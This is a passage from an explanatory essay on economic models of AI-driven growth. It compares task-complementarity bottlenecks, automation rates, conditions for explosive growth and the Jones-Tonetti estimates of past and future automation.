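Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years and a limited set of tasks. Over a longer period, AI may keep taking on new tasks. Total spending on automated work could then hold steady or rise, even if each automated task keeps getting cheaper.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the model that much of this research builds on. (The two Joneses are Charles, whose puzzle about computers came up at the start, and Benjamin, who studies innovation at Northwestern University.) As in Jones and Tonetti's framework, tasks are complements and capital does a fraction β of them. If K is capital, L is labour and A is general productivity, output is

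Y = A·[β^(1/σ)·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = A / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L).

The first term in the denominator measures how much the automated tasks hold output back, and the second measures how much the labour tasks do. Capital's share of income is the first term divided by the sum of the two. In this model, it also equals the automated tasks' share of GDP.

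### Two forces on capital's share

For any σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

With σ below 1, automating more tasks raises this ratio and accumulating capital lowers it.

Suppose machines do 60 per cent of tasks and the economy has 4.2 times as much capital as labour, measured by the work each can do. With σ at 0.5, capital then receives 35 per cent of income. The table shows what happens as capital doubles repeatedly, first with no further automation and then with just enough to keep capital's share at 35 per cent:

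| Capital relative to labour | Capital's share if β stays at 60% | Output in that case (start = 1) | β that keeps capital's share at 35% | Output in that case (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 35% | 1.0 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 8.4 | 21% | 1.2 | 68% | 1.6 |
| 17 | 12% | 1.4 | 75% | 2.6 |
| 33 | 6% | 1.4 | 81% | 4.4 |
| 67 | 3% | 1.5 | 86% | 7.8 |

Sixteen times as much capital raises output by only half without new automation, but nearly eightfold with it. Each automated task takes a shrinking share of spending in both cases.

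Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu built this balance into a growth model in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their model, inventors improve existing machines, which lowers capital's share, and design machines for new tasks, which raises it. These effects can offset each other and leave growth steady.

Automating more tasks raises output only if the economy has more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. When machines take over a task, the existing capital is spread over more tasks and the workers over fewer. Aghion and colleagues show that with σ below 1, automation therefore works like an increase in labour combined with a loss of capital.

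### Steady growth with ever fewer tasks for people

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining labour tasks each year, and nothing else improves. The workforce is constant, so each remaining task gets more labour, which raises output by x. The number of scarce tasks also falls, which raises output by a further x·σ/(1−σ). In the long run, growth per person is the sum of the two:

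x + x·σ/(1−σ) = x/(1−σ).

If x is 1 per cent and σ is 0.5, growth is 2 per cent a year, and it stays at that rate as β approaches 1. Starting from the economy in the table, people would do about 2 per cent of all tasks after 300 years but still earn roughly two thirds of all income.

The formula holds only if capital can grow as fast as output. Suppose people save 20 per cent of income, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and a dollar of capital would produce a dollar of output a year if machines did everything. Capital then can't grow faster than 0.20 × 1 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year. With σ at 0.5, the long-run results are these:

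| Remaining labour tasks automated each year (x) | Growth per person | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 6% | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 100% |

When the automation rate is above 7.5 per cent, machines become the scarce input and faster automation no longer raises long-run growth. Economies with complementary tasks can therefore grow at 2 per cent or 15 per cent a year, depending on the speed of automation. None of these economies grows explosively, because each settles at a constant growth rate.

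Growth behaves differently if general productivity A also rises. Aghion and colleagues show that when automation keeps capital's share of income constant,

output growth = growth of A + β × growth of capital.

The weight on capital is β rather than capital's income share, because the formula includes the contribution from new automation. If A grows by 1 per cent a year and capital grows about as fast as output, total growth is roughly 2.5 per cent when β is 60 per cent, 5 per cent when it is 80, and 10 per cent when it is 90. In one of their simulations, growth accelerates for 150 years while capital's share doesn't change.

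Automation also has to speed up on that path. In this example, with σ at 0.5, machines would have to take over about 0.75 per cent of the remaining labour tasks a year at first, and 4.5 per cent a year once β reached 90 per cent. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife edge, because automation has to speed up by exactly the right amount to keep capital's share constant.

### The last tasks

Long-run growth depends on what happens to the tasks that machines still can't do. If people's own productivity is constant and tasks are complements, there are four main cases:

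| Labour's remaining tasks | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Some tasks always need people | Output approaches a ceiling and growth stops |
| Machines take over a constant fraction of the remainder each year | Steady, at x/(1−σ) or the fastest rate at which capital can grow, whichever is lower |
| Machines take over a rising fraction each year but never finish | Growth accelerates, and can explode if machines also keep improving |
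| Machines can do every task from some date | Steady if capital's productivity is constant, explosive if it keeps rising |

The ceiling in the first case can be very high. In the economy from the earlier table, where machines do 60 per cent of tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited capital would raise output about 1.5-fold. The gain would be about 25-fold if machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, and about 2,500-fold if they could do 99 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the gain at 99 per cent would be about 230-fold. If 1 per cent of tasks will always need people, explosive growth cannot continue forever, but a takeoff could still last for decades.

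If automation never reaches every task, the outcome depends on what drives it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model firms that use data to automate tasks. Labour's share of tasks shrinks as a power law, which is slower than shrinking by a constant fraction each year. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, halving it would take 10 years starting from year 10, but 100 years starting from year 100. With a power-law decline, growth would fade away according to the formula x/(1−σ).

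*Data-Driven Automation* proves that once capital can accumulate, growth in this model still explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Data makes machines better at tasks they already do, extends the range of tasks they can do, and doesn't wear out. Slow automation at a given level of capital therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

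### When output becomes proportional to capital

Once machines can do every task, the labour term disappears from the production function and output becomes

Y = A·K.

Twice as many machines can do twice as much of every task, so output doubles. Some of that output is new machines, which do the same again. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful because each has fewer workers to operate it. With full automation this no longer happens, and capital grows at

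saving rate × A − depreciation.

With the numbers used above, that is 15 per cent a year, which is about seven times the usual growth rate of income per person but still constant. If A rises by 2 per cent a year, output initially grows by 17 per cent a year. The growth rate reaches 30 per cent after about 25 years and keeps rising, because better machines produce more machines.

Full automation makes capital a perfect substitute for labour within each task, so the scarcity of workers stops mattering even if the tasks are complements and every one remains essential. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek state more generally that capital accumulation can drive growth on its own if σ between capital and labour as a whole exceeds 1 and each machine is productive enough. Growth accelerates if capital's productivity also keeps rising.

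Their review covers several complications:

- *Saving.* People might save less as they get richer. Under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.
- *Machines that only make machines.* Suppose capital can reproduce itself without labour, but consumption still needs people. If σ in consumption is exactly 1 and capital receives a third of income there, capital growth of 15 per cent a year gives consumption growth of 5 per cent. If σ is below 1, consumption eventually grows only as fast as labour's own productivity.
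- *Natural resources.* Suppose land and other fixed resources always receive 5 per cent of income. Growth then settles at 1/0.05, or 20, times the growth of A. If A grows by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when capital receives a third of income. If resources and everything else are complements, the resources' share of income rises towards 100 per cent and growth eventually stops.

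Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't need a sudden leap in technology. Suppose a robot can do everything a worker does and costs $1 million. In a model where other capital receives a third of income, firms start buying these robots once they have $500,000 of equipment per worker. So rising wages would eventually make the robots profitable even if they never got cheaper, as long as they could be built.

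The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that results like these depend on output being exactly proportional to capital, and that growth eventually settles down if returns diminish even slightly. The natural-resource example shows that this is right about the very long run, but also that it may matter little for a takeoff, since growth of 20 per cent a year would still be about ten times faster than today's.

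A stronger objection is that machines might not keep improving at every task. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while physical laws limit the efficiency of power plants. Baumol's problem can therefore return after full automation, with slow-improving machines limiting growth as workers did before. Suppose 80 per cent of capital costs came from tasks in which machines never improved, and σ between tasks was 0.5. Even infinite progress in the other tasks would raise A by only 56 per cent. Long-run growth would rise from 15 to 26 per cent a year and then level off.

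### A small sector that produces ideas

Research and development accounts for only about 3 per cent of the economy. By Hulten's rule, making it 1 per cent more productive should raise total output by about 0.03 per cent. That figure is a reasonable estimate of what the extra research is worth at current prices, but a poor guide to how it affects later growth.

Any number of firms can use a new idea at once. If research raises productivity across the economy by 1 per cent a year, and researchers become permanently twice as productive, growth rises to 2 per cent a year at first. If it stayed there, productivity after 30 years would be 35 per cent higher than otherwise, possibly with no change in buyers' spending on research.

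A sector that makes its own inputs can also matter more than its sales to final buyers suggest. AI research is an extreme case because its product, better AI, can do AI research. Growth in such a sector depends on how much an improvement raises the sector's own output in the next round, which final buyers' spending does not directly affect.

Ideas get harder to find, which slows the process. Let d be the percentage increase in research needed to keep technology growing at the same rate after it has improved by 1 per cent. If AI replaces people in every research task and a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises research by more than d per cent, growth accelerates. In simple versions of this model, output becomes infinite in finite time, which economists call a singularity. For example, suppose technology initially grows by 2 per cent a year and each 1 per cent improvement raises its growth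 rate by 0.5 per cent, so the first raises it to 2.01 per cent. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and the singularity comes after 100 years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

Aghion and colleagues show that complementary research tasks can prevent this. If the number of researchers is constant and machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, technology grows at

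x / ((1−σ)·d).

With x at 1 per cent, σ at 0.5 and d at 1, growth is 2 per cent a year. If d is 3, it is about 0.7 per cent. Growth is steady in both cases, even though machines end up doing nearly all research.

If σ between tasks is exactly 1, growth can explode without full automation. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks both in research and in the production of goods, and d is 0.5. Growth explodes if a 1 per cent increase in the stock of ideas directly raises output by more than 0.5 per cent. (Trammell found an error in the original proof and supplied a correct one.)

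### Bottlenecks within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research when research tasks are complements. In his main example, σ is 0.5, and machines do half of the research tasks and receive a third of the research budget. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers.

| Change in AI | Research progress per dollar |
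|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at everything machines already do | 2.25 times as fast |
| Infinitely productive at half of what machines do | 1.44 times |
| Takes over all human tasks, with machines no better than today | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive and takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive and takes over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| Infinitely productive and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

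Even the first figure assumes that laboratories can hire more people. When machines become infinitely productive, laboratories can spend their whole budget on researchers and hire 50 per cent more of them. If the number of researchers were fixed, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Benjamin Jones sets his threshold for transformative AI at making progress ten times as fast. To reach it, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 per cent, machines need to become only about ten times as productive. He concludes that automating many tasks matters more than extreme ability at a few.

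His evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes mainly from an earlier study of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study varied the people in a team rather than the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He also notes that a computer takes a minute to do statistical calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast.

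Benjamin Jones also points to a "double bottleneck," in which slow tasks limit progress within each field and slow fields limit overall growth. Drug testing and construction, for example, would limit overall growth if AI transformed software but hardly changed them.

Faster innovation could also reduce firms' incentives to innovate. Aghion and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new products replace old ones so quickly that human research is no longer profitable, and growth tapers off. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), automating more research tasks can at first encourage firms to combine ideas from distant fields. Beyond a certain point, competitors catch up so fast that firms prefer safer, incremental projects. Progress may still speed up because these projects succeed more often.

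### How automation could outrun the bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones's calculations show the immediate effect of a given improvement in AI. They leave out the possibility that faster research will produce more automation, and the case for an explosion is based on this feedback.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that improve one another's technology. Better chips help software research, for example, and better software helps chip design. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

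For example, suppose d is 2, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology requires 2 per cent more research to maintain the growth rate. If the improvement adds 1.5 per cent to research by making other sectors' tools better and 0.7 per cent by raising research budgets, the total is 2.2 per cent and growth accelerates, though neither kind of feedback would be enough alone. Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity remains possible when tasks are bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. In one simple simulation, it arrives within six years.

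The most explicit account of what "fast enough" means comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He models AI research with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Tasks are complements, and AI never learns to do all of them. Progress in AI helps research in two ways:

- *Efficiency.* A 1 per cent improvement in technology lets the same computers do η per cent more work on automated tasks.
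- *Capability.* A 1 per cent improvement also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent.

Progress explodes if and only if

η > d and μ > (1−σ)·d.

A high η can't make up for a low μ, or the reverse. If η is too low, AI can do many tasks, but the fixed supply of computing has to be spread across all of them. If μ is too low, computers do a huge amount of work on the automated tasks, but the tasks people still do limit growth.

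Tadepalli estimates each side of the condition as a return, η/d for efficiency and μ/((1−σ)·d) for capability. Progress explodes if both returns exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and progress explodes in 49 per cent of his simulations. That percentage mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency, since existing estimates of its rate of progress differ by a factor of ten.

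The model also leaves out some possible bottlenecks. It counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't cover a shortage of computing for training new models or running experiments.

### The condition on which the two sides differ

Both sides can accept that σ is below 1. A lower σ raises the rate of automation needed for an explosion, but only up to a limit. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology has to shrink the set of human-only tasks by more than 0.5·d per cent if σ is 0.5, and by more than d per cent if σ is zero. If each further 1 per cent improvement shrinks the set by more than d per cent and also raises machines' productivity by more than d per cent, progress explodes however strongly the tasks complement one another.

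The steady growth in Aghion and colleagues' research model lies exactly on this boundary. They fix the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, so faster technological progress doesn't speed up automation, whereas in Tadepalli's model it does. The disagreement is therefore about whether μ stays above (1−σ)·d as the remaining tasks become fewer and harder.

Growth can even explode while all automated tasks together take a shrinking share. In Tadepalli's model, this happens if both returns exceed 1 and the return to efficiency is the higher of the two. Suppose σ is 0.5, d is 1, η is 2 and μ is 0.6, and that machines begin with 60 per cent of research tasks and 35 per cent of the value of research. By the time technology has improved 100-fold:

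- machines do 97.5 per cent of the tasks;
- their share of the value of research has fallen to about 3 per cent;
- technology is growing 3.7 times as fast as at the start, and is still accelerating.

The machines' share falls because their work becomes plentiful faster than they take over new tasks. But people concentrate on so few tasks that total research still grows fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Tadepalli's central estimates, however, capability improves faster than efficiency, so the machines' share would rise during an explosion.

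The evidence that μ will stay high comes from a limited set of tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the longest software and research tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled every four to seven months. To convert length into a share of tasks, he assumes that the frequency of very long tasks follows a particular mathematical pattern. He also assumes that each improvement in AI will keep removing the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If even 1 per cent of the work needed people for some reason other than its length, such as legal responsibility for a decision, μ would eventually fall to zero and the explosion would end.

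An explosion in software research would also have to spread to physical production before the whole economy could grow explosively. Aghion and colleagues think physical tasks are clearly essential, so unlimited machine intelligence might raise output only modestly if it didn't improve how those tasks are done. If it could design ever better robots, factories and power supplies, output would explode too. METR's measurements of software and research tasks provide little evidence on how quickly that could happen.

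## How large and how fast are the gains in models fitted to data?

The theory does not specify how strongly tasks complement one another or how fast machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti estimate both using US data since 1950, and conclude that any explosion of growth will be slow because of weak links. They revised the paper several times during 2026. Unless otherwise dated, the figures below come from version 0.4 of 29 March, which has a warning on its title page that "the numbers may change".

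### Infinite productivity in some tasks

Suppose AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti show that total output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of all costs that those tasks account for today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

For example, when σ is 0.5, output is inversely proportional to a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each term equals that group's share of costs. Infinite productivity removes a group's term, so the sum falls from 1 to 1 − s and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A lower σ makes the exponent smaller, because the remaining tasks hold output back more. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces this reasoning to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed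 the space shuttle Challenger.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume it has a cost share of one third, half of what the economy pays to labour. With σ at 0.3, they calculate that infinitely productive cognitive work would make the economy 18 per cent richer (19 per cent without rounding).

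The formula holds the output of every other task fixed. In the cognitive case, workers who now earn half of all wages stop producing anything. If labour were the only input and these workers moved to the remaining tasks, output there would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and total output would rise by the same factor again. The exponent would become σ/(1−σ) + 1, which equals 1/(1−σ). This is simple arithmetic rather than a result from the paper, but it raises the gain from cognitive work to nearly 80 per cent:

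| σ | Gain from software | Gain from cognitive work | Gain from cognitive work if the freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 158% | 286% |

(The last column treats labour as the only input.)

The same difference explains why the earlier table on Hulten's theorem shows a gain of 4 per cent when a sector with 2 per cent of spending becomes almost infinitely productive and σ is 0.5. The calculations in that table assume that inputs can move between sectors.

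Real economies lie between the last two columns. Programmers can't become electricians quickly, and once retrained they would need tools and vehicles. If the freed workers doubled the labour in the remaining human tasks but all machines stayed in their current tasks, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is best read as a short-run effect. Jones and Tonetti do let workers concentrate on fewer tasks in their full growth model.

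The formula also gives the 19 per cent gain that Jones calculated for a case where cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, but only when σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.3 the gain would be 35 per cent, and with σ at 0.5 output would double.

Even a one-off gain can raise growth while it is happening. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a σ of 0.5, which implies a gain of 50 per cent from cognitive work. They noted that if this gain came within a decade, it could raise annual growth by about 5 percentage points.

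### Estimates for the next decade

Infinite productivity is a thought experiment, whereas Acemoglu assumes only modest cost savings. He estimates that TFP would grow by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.1 points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or roughly 7 per cent over the decade.

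Weak links explain little of this tenfold difference. Suppose AI cuts costs by 30 per cent in tasks that make up 5 per cent of GDP, and inputs can move freely. TFP rises by 1.6 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 1.8 per cent if σ is 1. For savings of this size, the result depends almost entirely on which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on them. σ matters only when some tasks improve so much that they are no longer a significant cost.

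### Measuring seventy years of automation

To learn how automation has affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. No statistical agency collects this. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They used it in two steps:

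1. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks, such as attaching tyres or installing windscreens in car making. Each had to be something that people could do in principle, and that the industry did in 1950 as well as today.
2. For each task, it estimated how far machines had taken over at roughly ten-year intervals, with percentages for partial automation.

The automated share β is the equally weighted average across tasks. For the private business sector, it rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

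Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and there are several reasons to treat it with caution. The lists exclude work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, which the model treats as a new way of doing an old task. If people do most of the new work, the measured automation rate is too high. An equally weighted average also depends on how finely the list divides the work. For example, splitting management into ten tasks instead of one would lower β. The published instructions for car making refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture instructions. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results and promised to improve them.

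### How much faster do machines improve than people?

Labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year in the private business sector. Automation contributed to this growth by letting the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Its contribution equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year.

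That leaves about −0.1 per cent a year for people's own improvement at their tasks and all other sources of growth. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so better machines must account for the 1.3-point difference. Their contribution is weighted by capital's 35 per cent share of income. Dividing 1.3 by 0.35 gives a gap of 3.6 points a year between machine and human productivity growth, after allowing for rounding.

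The official data already remove the effect of more schooling, so it is less odd than it may seem that people hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

The 3.6 points are a lower bound if the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at chess or long calculations, so machines should first take over work that people do slowly and therefore expensively. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether this holds across the economy.

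### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines took on no new tasks after 1950 but improved as fast as they actually did at the tasks they already performed.

Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 per cent to almost nothing by 2023, whereas it actually rose to 42 per cent. Machines' progress contributes to growth in proportion to capital's share, so nearly all of that contribution would have disappeared, and with it 87 per cent of TFP growth. This is the shrinking-share argument applied to a fixed set of tasks. On this account, the US economy avoided this outcome because machines kept taking on new tasks.

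The loss is smaller in individual industries. If automation had stopped in 1987, TFP growth would have been 57 per cent lower in car making, 50 per cent lower in retail and software, and 20 per cent lower in computers. In agriculture, stopping automation in 1950 would have lowered TFP growth by 28 per cent. Jones and Tonetti attribute much of the difference to the dates, since a freeze in 1987 has had less time to take effect.

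The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines at the same rate even if there were no new tasks for machines to do. In practice, some research would have shifted elsewhere, perhaps towards helping people do their remaining tasks, which would have reduced the loss.

The share of past growth that came from automation therefore depends on the definition. It is zero if we count only the moment a task switches to machines, and at least 87 per cent if we count everything that machines contributed after taking over a task since 1950. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk from February, gives "around half".

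The results also depend heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates. For the private business sector, Jones and Tonetti report:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth from people's improvement and other sources, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Gap between machine and human productivity growth, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
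| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In software it falls below zero. So the accounting establishes a large gap only if the estimated automation rate is roughly right. Machines may still have improved faster than people, because the true gap can be larger than the bound. The bound for the computer industry is less sensitive, and is still 2.0 points at half the rate.

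A loss of more than 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen without automation. With σ at 0.5, everything else must have lowered TFP by at least 0.9 per cent a year. That is possible, for example if firms increasingly put workers and capital to the wrong uses, but it is hard to believe that this continued for seventy years.

### Two simulations

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let research determine how fast machines improve. New ideas make machines better at every task, and firms automate a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person. Output rises, and a constant fraction of it pays for more research, which produces more ideas, a feedback they call a flywheel. Ideas also get harder to find. After technology improves by 1 per cent, keeping it improving at the same rate takes 3 per cent more research.

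One of the model's two simulations continues the pattern of the private business sector, with a gap of 3.6 points between machines and people. In the other, the whole economy improves as the computer industry did, with a gap of 9.5 points and an automation rate of about 4 per cent a year.

| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy improves as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
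| Later growth | about 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but the path looks the same as in the other cases for 75 years | output becomes infinite around 2060 |
| If 3 per cent of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth, because the tasks that people still do hold the economy back. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes no visible difference until few tasks are left for people.

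The date of 2060 in the faster simulation depends on growth starting at 4.2 per cent in 2020, but US income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent. It is better to read the result as an explosion about 40 years after the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry. If that change began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

### Why the long-run forecast is fragile

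The two simulations differ in the strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If faster output growth leads to more research, Φ measures how much of the extra growth comes back through new ideas and automation. From historical data, they estimate it as

Φ ≈ (people's own productivity growth + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth.

For the private business sector this is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1, and for the computer industry it is about 2. The 0.5 per cent for people is an assumption. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth still explodes when Φ is above 1. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the population growth rate of 1 per cent a year.

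The full model gives a Φ of 0.95 if past patterns continue, so growth eventually settles at 19 per cent a year, almost ten times today's rate. But the transition is so slow that growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075.

Small errors matter a great deal when Φ is this close to 1. At 0.9, long-run growth would be 9 per cent, and at 1 it would explode. If the automation rate were half of what ChatGPT estimated, Φ would be between about 0.57 and 0.77, depending on how much of the unexplained growth came from people's own improvement. Growth would then settle between 1.3 and 3.4 per cent a year. A plausible error in one measurement could therefore lower the estimate from nearly 20 per cent to less than today's growth rate.

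The paper's revisions show the same sensitivity. In the January slides, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5. The gap between machines and people was 6.2 points, and Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even if some task always needed people. A simplified formula gave 178 years until the explosion. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3 and Φ had fallen below 1, so the corresponding simulation no longer exploded.

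The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. In the January version of the paper, output was 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above by 2060. In the March version, the 2060 figure was 13 per cent. The faster simulation has changed more. In slides from 1 May, Jones showed growth rising to 13 per cent by 2040, up from nearly 10 per cent in March. The Bayesian Investor post of July cites a σ of 0.2, which suggests that σ has since been lowered again.

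### Is 0.3 the right elasticity for AI?

The σ of 0.3 is based on the three studies of capital and labour mentioned earlier. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) surveyed the published estimates and argued for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young (2025) found about 0.4 to 0.5.

These are upper limits for σ between tasks, so 0.3 is compatible with all three studies, but Oberfield and Raval's results would also allow 0.5 or more. For cognitive work, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the static gain from 19 to 50 per cent.

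σ can stay the same even if AI is, as people often object, a much better substitute for workers than earlier machines were. In this model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, so better AI appears as a faster automation rate. So an economist who thinks σ is 0.3 and an engineer who thinks AI will replace most office workers don't necessarily disagree.

A more serious problem is that AI may improve cognitive tasks far more than physical ones, and none of these studies measures σ between those two groups. The model uses the same σ for every pair of tasks. Some cognitive work can replace physical work. For example, better planning can save a delivery driver many miles, and a remote diagnosis can save a technician's visit. Other tasks, such as writing software and bathing a patient, can hardly substitute for each other at all. The average σ between cognitive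 and physical tasks could be higher or lower than 0.3, and it could change as cognitive work becomes almost free. We can learn little about such an extreme case from estimates based on ordinary differences in the cost of capital and labour.

In the growth accounting in their January slides, Jones and Tonetti also tried a σ of 0.75, which implied that people's productivity and all other sources of growth together fell by at least 4.3 per cent a year. That isn't credible, so σ can't be this high if ChatGPT's automation rate is right.

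But the automation rate might be wrong instead. The accounting depends mainly on the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, so different combinations of the two fit the past almost equally well. An automation rate of 0.85 per cent and a σ of 0.65 give the same 2.4 points as 1.7 per cent and 0.3. With σ at 0.65, infinitely productive cognitive work would more than double output even if the freed workers did nothing else. The historical data therefore can't confirm the small static gain without a more accurate measure of automation.

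### How fast could machines take over the remaining tasks?

In the Bayesian Investor post, the blogger expects robots to match a typical worker at general-purpose labour around 2030, but thinks Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blogger believes this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work for at least several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The blogger predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these the economy needs to grow. Dementia care and sport might still be done by people, but the blogger thinks this wouldn't hold back industrial expansion.

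These views imply very different rates of automation. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If automation continued at its historical rate, they would do about 17 per cent in 2030, and at the computer industry's rate they would do about 14 per cent. For their share to fall to 1 per cent by then, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks at about 42 per cent a year, ten times the computer industry's rate.

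If that happened, the model would produce very fast growth. Suppose machines can do every task from 2030, improve by 10 per cent a year, and start with today's ratio of output to capital. Suppose also, as Jones and Tonetti do, that people invest a fifth of output and that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Growth would then be about 13 per cent in 2030 and 27 per cent in 2040, close to the 30 per cent that the blogger predicts. This rough calculation leaves out any further acceleration in research.

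The blogger also argues that σ no longer matters once human labour stops limiting growth. That is right about labour, but scarce resources and machines that improve slowly can limit growth in a fully automated economy in the same way, and σ would determine how much. The blogger expects energy to be one such limit.

The post's evidence about robots is the weakest part of its case. It extends METR's findings on software and research tasks to physical work, and cites two research projects on robot dexterity. It describes the remaining problems as ordinary hardware engineering plus more data and computing for training. Jones offers driverless cars as a counterexample. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for driverless vehicles in 2005, and more than 20 years later the technology is still spreading. The blogger could answer that those early cars could only drive, whereas newer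 systems apply what they learn from one task to others. That might shorten the delay, but a robot must also be reliable, affordable and available in large numbers before it can replace many workers.

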